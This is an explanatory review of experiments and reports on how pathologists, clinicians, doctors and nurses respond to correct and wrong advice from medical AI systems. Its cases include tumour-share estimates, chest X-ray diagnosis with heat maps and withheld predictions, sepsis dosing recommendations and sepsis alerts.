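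Some of that difference would appear even if the pathologists couldn't tell good advice from bad. When a first estimate is badly wrong, a fresh look will often bring the next one closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI's estimate. Bad advice could still do harm at a weight of 0.30. In the example above, an AI estimate of 40% would move the pathologist from 20% to 26%.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up the four experience categories, so those with more than 15 years' experience scored roughly 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Relying less on the AI would protect them from some wrong advice but also make them slower to accept a useful correction.

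Such corrections could be valuable. Hatanaka and colleagues compared estimates of the tumour share in 204 lung cancer samples by hospital pathologists, a committee of three specialists and an AI program. The hospital pathologists' estimates were higher than the committee's in half of the samples and lower in about a third. They differed from the committee's by more than 20 percentage points in 41 samples, while the AI's did so in 35. Mutation tests failed in five samples. The committee and the AI estimated the tumour share at below 30% in all five, but the hospital pathologists had estimated it at 30% or more in four. Five failures are too few to show that the AI would have prevented them.

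Moving only part of the way towards the AI's estimate limits the damage when the AI is wrong, but it can also leave a large human error mostly uncorrected. For one 87-year-old woman, the hospital's estimate was 80%, the AI's 25% and the committee's 20%. A pathologist who moved 44% of the way from 80% towards the AI's figure would arrive at about 56%, and even moving 74% of the way would only bring the estimate down to about 39%.

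### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

The AI and the pathologist may also be wrong in the same direction. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. The participants, tasks and several results match those described above, so the paper appears to be another analysis of the same experiment.

The researchers selected cases in which the pathologist's estimate was wrong by more than five points both before and after seeing the AI's. In 78 of these, the AI's estimate was also wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the pathologist's first estimate. In 139 others, it was more than 15 points away from the first estimate.

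| | AI repeated the pathologist's error | AI's estimate was far from the pathologist's |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the pathologist's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach's team interprets this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When the two estimates are close together, it is hard to separate their effects on the final answer statistically, and the difference between 0.60 and 0.43 could be due to chance. The pathologists might also have been more confident because the images looked easier. Finally, the researchers selected only estimates that were still wrong at the end, which left out pathologists who corrected themselves even though the AI had agreed with them.

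Time pressure seemed to weaken the pattern, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that hurried pathologists leaned more on the AI whether or not it agreed with their own estimates.

Other research suggests that an AI's agreement discourages people from reconsidering. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues found that 81 people without medical training changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when an AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Neither result shows how many people would have changed their minds without advice, and that number might also have been small.

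Any safeguard that relies on disagreement can miss false confirmation. Suppose a laboratory asks for a second reader whenever the pathologist and the AI fall on opposite sides of 25% or differ by more than 15 points. If the pathologist estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, the laboratory brings in a second reader. If the true share is 15% but the pathologist estimates 30% and the AI estimates 35%, it doesn't, and it tests an unsuitable sample.

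The rule can also fail when the pathologist started with the right answer. If the AI's 40% is already on the screen and pulls the pathologist's estimate from 20% to 29%, the two estimates are 11 points apart and on the same side of the line. To catch this, the laboratory would have to record the pathologist's estimate before showing the AI's and apply the rule to that first number.

Dufraing and colleagues recommend taking extra care with estimates near a test's minimum and discussing them with the molecular laboratory. This advice would cover the sample with estimates of 30% and 35%, because both are close to 25%, but not a sample that the pathologist and the AI both put at 60% when the true share was 20%.

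Asking a second pathologist to check such samples may not be enough. In *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis*, three readers had an average agreement score of 0.59 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Their scores against the reference values were only 0.26 to 0.28. A laboratory would need careful cell counts for a random sample of slides, including those on which everyone had agreed, to find out how often its pathologists and its software make the same mistake.

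## Chest X-rays, biased models and withheld predictions

Researchers at the University of Michigan have run trials of two safeguards against wrong AI advice. One explains the AI's output to the clinician, and the other withholds the output when it is likely to be wrong. Both trials involved working out why a hospital patient has acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood or remove enough carbon dioxide from it.

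Three common causes of breathlessness need different treatments. Pneumonia is a lung infection, and the standard treatment is antibiotics. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs, so doctors give diuretics, which make the kidneys pass more water. In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the airways are narrow and inflamed, and steroids reduce the inflammation. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so the clinician has to answer three yes-or-no questions. Fluid from a failing heart can also look like an infection on a chest X-ray.

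### Models built to be wrong

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the trial of explanations in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each participant received nine vignettes with a patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The first two had no AI advice, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six included AI advice, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

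The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six AI vignettes and systematically wrong about one disease in the other three. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three faulty versions of the model. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these versions.

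The researchers built these biases deliberately, but similar ones can arise by accident. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could associate being female with lower risk.

The pneumonia errors were plausible because pneumonia is common in people over 80 and the biased model was right about those who had it. Its only possible error was to diagnose pneumonia in patients without it. The Hospitalist reports that the biased predictions mainly reduced clinicians' specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have. This is expected when all the errors in the predictions are false positives.

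Clinicians were right in 73% of their baseline assessments. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw heat maps with the biased predictions lost about two points less than those who saw the predictions alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heat maps to 7.2 points better, so a useful benefit is still possible. Even a 7.2-point benefit would not make up for a loss of 11.3 points.

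As a rough estimate, the loss from the biased model would cancel the gain from the accurate one if about one case in five triggered the bias (2.9 ÷ 14.2). The software could therefore leave a hospital with many very old patients worse off while benefiting one with younger patients.

### Why an irrelevant heat map can go unnoticed

For one of the biased versions, the researchers trained a model to predict the patient's age and presented its output as a likelihood of pneumonia. On an X-ray published by the University of Michigan, the heat map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a clue to age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice such explanations and disregard the prediction.

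In Pesapane's mammography experiment, where heat maps did seem to help, the map could conflict with the altered rating. In Jabbour's trial the same faulty model produced both, as it would in a hospital. Jabbour's maps were also more obviously wrong than most maps in real use would be, which should have made the fault easier to catch.

A heat map cannot show that the model was estimating age. To catch the fault, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, notice that they fall on bone, and conclude that the pneumonia score is useless for this patient. Ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a coloured patch on a rib may seem to mark the lung behind it. Most participants were not specialists in reading images, and they had seen too few heat maps to know what a good one looked like.

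A clinician may also have other reasons to believe the score. An 82-year-old with a cough and a fever might well have pneumonia whichever part of the X-ray the heat map highlights, and a clinician who already finds that diagnosis convincing has little reason to study the map. The accuracy figures don't show whether clinicians misread the maps or ignored them, and better teaching about heat maps would help only those who misread them.

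Heat maps may add little for specialists even when the AI is usually right. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

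### Withholding the doubtful predictions

If clinicians cannot recognise bad predictions, designers can have the system withhold those that are likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the clinician. This is called selective prediction. Researchers usually evaluate it by simulation, using the AI's recorded answer where the system would have shown one and the clinician's unaided answer everywhere else. This assumes that clinicians who know a prediction has been withheld decide exactly as they would without AI.

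In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. About three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's scores, which ran from 0 to 100 for each disease. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful scores.

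The model made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 cases. The researchers withheld 28 of them, of which only about 10% were correct. They could choose these so well because at least four physicians had already reviewed each patient's records to establish the diagnoses. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some bad predictions and hide more good ones. The trial therefore tested how clinicians respond to an almost ideal version of the safeguard.

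The results below cover only the doubtful predictions. The researchers estimated each row separately, so the accuracy and error rates don't fit together exactly.

| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
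| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Disease diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Disease missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored almost all of the lost accuracy in diagnosis but less than half of it in treatment. It eliminated the excess of unnecessary treatments, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the diseases that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure. A patient with bacterial pneumonia who gets no antibiotics can deteriorate quickly, whereas an unnecessary course is usually less dangerous.

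The 42% rate of missed treatments is worse than with no AI, but clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed almost as many (41%) and also gave far more unnecessary treatments. A hospital that already uses such a model would therefore probably do better to withhold its doubtful outputs. The simulations also assume that withholding a prediction does no harm, which a hospital without such a model has reason to doubt.

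The rise in missed treatments warrants some caution. The researchers preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but their main text reports treatment decisions. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but not by a statistically significant amount. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected every comparison with them. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two AI groups, but the researchers tested each group against the unaided baseline instead.

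On the other 107 predictions, where the model was right 91% of the time, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group that had the doubtful ones withheld. Averaged over all the predictions for these 45 patients, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points with the doubtful predictions withheld and by about 1.5 points with everything shown, despite the harm done where the model was wrong.

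### How silence can reassure

In an invented case, a 74-year-old man with breathlessness and a fever has both heart failure and pneumonia. The AI gives him a score of 88 for heart failure and 15 for COPD, but for pneumonia the screen shows only a message that the model defers to the doctor. The doctor sees fluid on the X-ray and agrees that he has heart failure, which explains his breathlessness. Nothing on the screen supports a second diagnosis, so she orders a diuretic and no antibiotics. Without the AI, she would have had to assess all three diseases herself and might have given more thought to his fever.

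Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why this might happen. Clinicians may take a withheld prediction to mean that the AI found no disease. Or the diseases with visible scores may come to mind more easily and so seem more likely, which psychologists call availability bias. This bias could occur even if clinicians understood the message correctly.

The error rates give some support to the idea that clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean "no". Among patients who had the disease, the doubtful predictions were mostly scores that wrongly made it look unlikely. Clinicians who saw those scores missed 41% of the treatments, and clinicians who saw no score missed 42%, so withholding a score seems to have misled them about as much as showing a wrongly low one. Clinicians with withheld predictions also missed more diseases than those without AI but diagnosed fewer that were absent, as one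 would expect if withholding predictions made them generally readier to rule a disease out. The rate of unnecessary treatment fits this explanation less well, because it stayed about the same as without AI.

The researchers had tried to prevent this misreading. Participants in the withholding group first had to select a statement saying that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. The survey also asked for a likelihood for each disease, so nobody could forget the one without a score. Omission errors could be more common in a hospital, where clinicians don't fill in such a form for every patient.

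Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed to cope better when the AI withheld predictions. Their treatment accuracy was the same as without AI, 61%, and their missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, compared with a rise from 30% to 43% among clinicians without such experience. This could mean that people learn to treat a withheld prediction as neutral. But the experienced group had only 78 members, who were older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The survey question covered decision-support tools in general, so some of that experience may have been with simple alerts rather than AI.

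Jabbour's team proposes formal training so that clinicians keep considering the withheld conditions. Another option is to withhold the AI's whole output for a patient when any part of it is doubtful, so that no visible scores draw attention away from the missing one. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation by Bondi and colleagues, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. For the invented patient, though, withholding everything would also hide a correct heart failure score. Nobody seems to have tested with clinicians whether it is better to withhold only the doubtful scores or the whole output.

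### Identical advice from an AI or a radiologist

These trials compare AI advice with no advice, so they don't show whether wrong advice does more harm when it comes from a computer. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this by changing only the stated source of the advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and half from an experienced radiologist.

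The label made no reliable difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group, but the quality of the advice did. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points more accurate. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so these differences include both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice.

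Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but followed it just as often. Clinicians' stated attitudes to AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. The same caution applies to *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), in which staff using chest X-ray software in Manila said that disagreeing with it prompted them to examine the patient more thoroughly. They may well have done so, but interviews can't show how often this led to the right answer.

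Gaube and colleagues also found that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others never did. They conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice. But each physician saw only two such cases, so luck could produce much of this pattern. These figures mean that radiologists were wrong in about half of these cases. If every radiologist had the same one-in-two chance of error on each case, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, close to the 28% observed for each.

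Wrong advice was especially damaging in cases where the disease was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss abnormalities. A physician who doesn't know to check those areas has no judgement of their own to weigh against a plausible suggestion, whatever its source.

In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians advice that was always correct. Some of it came with marks on the X-ray showing where the disease was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among internal and emergency medicine physicians, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists gained 3.4%, which could have been due to chance.

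This time the label mattered somewhat. When the X-ray had no marks, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high with the AI label as with the radiologist label. Physicians may have trusted the AI slightly more, which would have helped because the advice was always correct. The label could do harm if they also trusted the AI more when it was wrong, but the experiment included no wrong advice to test this.

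These experiments suggest that most of the harm comes from wrong advice, whatever its source. If so, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for the problem, an objection critics have also raised about trials of language models. Warning clinicians to distrust computers would then do less good than giving them the time and skill to check a suggestion. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment were already more sceptical of AI, but their scepticism didn't protect them from wrong advice.

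The radiologists rated wrong advice much lower than correct advice, whereas the other physicians hardly distinguished between them. When the advice was wrong, radiologists reached the wrong diagnosis in about 50% of cases, compared with 62% for the other physicians. Part of that gap must reflect the radiologists' greater skill with X-rays. The other physicians had the most to gain from good advice, especially when it showed them where to look, so withholding AI from them would prevent some errors but also deprive them of the corrections they need most.

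The 2021 experiment varied only the label on the advice, which removed several ordinary differences between a computer and a colleague. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, by the same researchers, points out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software may give its answer before they have looked, and a biased model can repeat the same mistake for every patient over 80. Human experts had also written the errors labelled as AI advice, so the experiment cannot show how often clinicians would reject a computer's mistakes for looking unlike human ones, as Moberg's observers did.

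## Sepsis treatment: unsafe doses and contested alerts

Researchers could mark the answers in the chest X-ray experiments because each patient either had pneumonia or did not. Many treatment decisions have no clear right answer. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, choose drug doses hour by hour, and often nobody can say even afterwards which dose would have been best. Sepsis affects up to 50 million people a year and kills about a fifth of them (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Hospitals also use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, and some nurses say they have had to act on warnings they believed were wrong.

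### Why a wrong dose can look reasonable

In severe sepsis the blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors give intravenous fluids to refill the vessels, and vasopressors such as noradrenaline to tighten them. Too little of either leaves the organs short of blood. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor strains the heart and can cut off blood flow to the fingers or gut. Researchers don't yet know how to work out the best combination for an individual, which depends on the patient's heart, kidneys and stage of illness.

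Doctors differ widely in how much fluid they give. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, asked 19 intensive care doctors to treat the same simulated patients. Their fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour, so an AI recommendation that was 200 ml an hour too high would look like an ordinary colleague's choice.

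In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an attempt to find better doses. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions lead to good results. It learned from hospital records of patients' condition, the doses they received and whether they survived, because it could not experiment on patients. For each condition and dose, it estimates a Q-value, a score for how well patients are likely to do after that dose if good decisions follow. It recommends the dose with the highest score.

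The AI Clinician learned from records, so it has little evidence about doses that doctors consider dangerous and rarely give. The sickest patients also tend to get the most vasopressor, which can make the drug look more harmful than it is. Micocci and colleagues cite past studies in which the AI Clinician outperformed doctors on average, but these were analyses of old records. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a plan to check the software's reliability in four British intensive care units. No results seem to have appeared.

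### A simulated ward round

Festor's team, which includes Komorowski, tested how doctors respond to this kind of advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. After assessing each patient, the doctor chose a fluid dose and a noradrenaline dose for the next hour. The AI's recommendation then appeared on a screen, and the doctor could keep or change the doses and ask for a senior or second opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

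The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the results show how doctors reacted, not how accurate the AI Clinician was. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, which the team defined as an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with already high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. This would have tightened the blood vessels and forced more blood backwards through the valves. Doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

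| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors would have stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. In about seven more cases they asked for another opinion instead, which brings the total to 92%. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the rejection rate and compares it with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% doesn't include requests for another opinion.

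The doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations, about half the rate at which Chanda's dermatology physicians and Pesapane's radiologists gave up correct answers. The measures differ, since a doctor who did not stop a dose would not necessarily have prescribed it. But the most likely reason for the gap is that the doses were extreme. Nagendran's team says it chose them to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, and expects borderline doses to be harder to judge. The doctors also had no time pressure, and they knew the AI had not yet been tested prospectively (on new patients).

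As with the pathologists' estimates of tumour cells, an unsafe dose could still influence doctors who would have stopped it. After unsafe advice, their vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 on average and ended up about 0.30 away from the AI's recommendation. If the changes were mostly towards the AI's dose, the doctors moved about a fifth of the way to it after both unsafe and safe advice. These estimates are rough because the distances come from only the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data. Festor and colleagues also found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far it moved doctors' doses towards the AI's. The doctors who changed their doses most also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have offered some protection.

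Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. This may not show under-reliance, because a doctor's own plan could be as good as the AI's. But suppose a hospital used a system that gave 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe. At the rates in this experiment, doctors would stop about 17 of the unsafe recommendations and 284 of the safe ones. If the system chose better doses than doctors, much of its benefit would be lost this way.

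### What the doctors looked at

The screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation. The first described how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, and the second gave the dose's predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. The third listed the five pieces of patient data that counted most, and the fourth listed the three past cases that most influenced the result. If explanations help doctors catch errors, one might expect doctors to study them more closely when the advice looks wrong.

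Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. Nagendran and colleagues report that these doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice.

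Festor's team takes this as a reason to doubt that explanations protect against unsafe advice, but the evidence is fairly weak. Nineteen doctors were too few to detect a modest increase, as Nagendran's team acknowledges. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so studying them more closely was unlikely to expose the error. And a doctor doesn't need an explanation to reject a huge dose of noradrenaline for someone with high blood pressure. Explanations would matter more for a dose that was only moderately wrong, but this experiment didn't include one.

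The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. So a hospital may learn little about whether its doctors use explanations by asking them if the explanations help.

### When the bedside nurse sides with the AI

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the bedside nurse supported the AI's recommendation. After the doctor decided whether to stop it, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted an unsafe dose they had just said they would stop.

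The paper reports this as a 5% success rate, but that figure includes doctors who had already accepted the unsafe dose and so had no correct decision to abandon. If 83% of the doctors had chosen to stop the dose, as in the unsafe cases overall, then about 32 had decided correctly and roughly 6% of them changed their minds. Because that is only two doctors, the true rate could be much higher or lower. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's benefits and limits and on the legal position might have prevented both changes.

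In a real hospital, the pressure might come from someone with more authority. The nurse in the experiment could not give the doctor orders and could argue only from a script. The experiment doesn't show what a junior doctor would do if a consultant took the AI's side, or what a nurse would do if a supervisor did.

Junior doctors wanted another opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, and the two groups stopped or referred almost the same share of unsafe recommendations (94% and 91%). Asking for another opinion protects patients only if a senior colleague is available and has not been misled by the same screen.

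### Newer studies of dosing advice

In an earlier study of the AI Clinician, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud as they each worked through four real cases with its recommendations. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* lists four ways they responded to the advice: ignoring it, relying on it, considering it or negotiating with it. Negotiating meant accepting part of a recommendation, for example the vasopressor dose but not the fluids. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not include these partial acceptances.

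In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used an AI system's real errors instead of invented ones. They first compared its recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 sepsis patients had received. The recommendations were better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases, such as those with conflicting information or other illnesses, where doctors are most likely to want help.

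The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions along with this imperfect advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it in 31.8%. Physicians who got less prescriptive advice, meant to leave more room for their own reasoning, did worse, choosing the optimal treatment in 42.9%.

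The result counts against the idea that vaguer advice is safer. Sivaraman's team suggests that a definite recommendation, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The comparison with the AI alone offers limited reassurance, because a physician can outperform a poor adviser and still do worse than they would have without it. Calling a dose "optimal" is also partly a judgement when the best dose is unknown.

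*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) notes that hospitals evaluate few clinical AI systems in practice and describes a plan to test one that advises on patients on ventilators with both sepsis and severe lung injury.

### Two nurses who disagreed with an alert

Sepsis alerts are much more common on hospital wards than AI dosing advice. The alert software monitors a patient's record and warns staff of possible sepsis. The alert usually contains no dose, but it can trigger a protocol that does. Under a common American protocol, patients with low blood pressure receive about 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about 1.8 litres for someone weighing 60 kg.

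*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press report by Perrone (2025), and Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) both tell the story of Adam Hart, an emergency department nurse in Henderson, Nevada, whose hospital's computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis. The protocol called for a large amount of fluid, given quickly. Hart examined the patient and found that she was on dialysis. He feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs because her failing kidneys could not remove it. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, but a nearby physician intervened.

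The articles differ on what happened next. Perrone writes that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids, while Scientific American reports that the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of fluids. Neither article cites the patient's records, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. It said that it treats AI as a tool to support its staff's judgement, not replace it.

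The alert may have been correct. According to Scientific American, the patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, so suspecting sepsis was reasonable, and leaving her untreated would also have been dangerous. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for after the alert. An exception for dialysis patients in the protocol might have prevented the dispute, whereas a more accurate sepsis model would not have.

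Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described a different problem to the Wall Street Journal in June 2023 (summarised in *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2023). An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong and thought the software had failed to account for his leukaemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative.

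UC Davis told the newspaper that its protocols are recommended, not required, and that nurses are not disciplined for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care. This statement and Beebe's account may both be accurate, if UC Davis was describing the written policy and Beebe was describing how she understood it on the ward. A nurse who expects to be punished for overriding an algorithm may follow it even if the policy doesn't require her to.

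Drawing blood may have been the right decision even though the test was negative. Cancer patients have a higher risk of sepsis, and a weakened immune system can hide the usual signs, such as fever, according to MDLinx's *AACR 2026*. A nurse who is confident that such a patient is well could also be wrong. If one alert in ten were right, catching that patient early might justify nine unnecessary blood tests.

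### Complying without being persuaded

Beebe did what the alert called for without changing her mind. Her action would look the same in the patient's record as that of a nurse who had believed the alert, so researchers who counted automation bias from such records would include her as well.

Beebe already doubted the alert and Hart already had a reason to reject the fluids, so they needed either the authority to depart from the protocol or quick access to someone who had it. Training clinicians to question AI, withholding doubtful outputs or asking clinicians for their own opinion first might instead help those who would otherwise believe wrong advice.

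Most of the experiments described so far could not have detected this kind of compliance, because participants answered with no supervisor, protocol or threat of discipline. These experiments measured how often advice changes a clinician's answer, but on a ward, the number of patients who receive the wrong treatment also depends on how many clinicians follow advice they don't believe.

There is little good evidence on how common that is. Becker's Hospital Review reports on a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union. About 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the system, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to. The survey shows that some nurses feel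 unable to act on their judgement, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many, because the union campaigns against these systems and the question covered much more than sepsis.

AI advice can also persuade nurses. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which inaccurate AI led to worse decisions. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025), so the result mostly concerns beginners. Compliance may also turn into belief over time. Clinicians warned the Journal that people penalised for overriding an AI will come to rely on it more.

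### How well sepsis alerts work

Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Bonnie Castillo, then executive director of National Nurses United, told a Senate forum that a widely used sepsis model, which she did not name, had missed over 67% of cases in an outside test (*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Epic says studies in clinical settings found that its model improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better.

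Cases the alert misses can lead to omission errors, as with the stroke software. Beebe said in a magazine published by National Nurses United (2024), "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off." The missing alerts did no harm because she had recognised those patients herself, but a less experienced nurse might have waited for an alert.

One reason alerts come late is that developers often train models to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). Even if a model predicted the formal onset perfectly, its alert could come too late to help,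 and a nurse who disagreed with the model might have recognised the sepsis before the model detected it.

False alarms are the more familiar complaint. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and he says following up false alerts can take him close to an hour. If he is right about the rate, those alerts are more accurate than many. Albert Wu, a Johns Hopkins researcher quoted in the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, says most earlier systems were wrong much more often than they were right. An alert that is right half the time justifies a quick look at the patient, but may not justify an hour of a nurse's time if other patients are sicker.

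### Evidence that alerts help patients

Wu helped evaluate TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner than it did for other patients with alerts. Clinicians probably confirmed the most obvious cases fastest, and those patients might have had early antibiotics anyway. The researchers adjusted for how patients first presented and how ill they were, but could not account for anything missing from the records.

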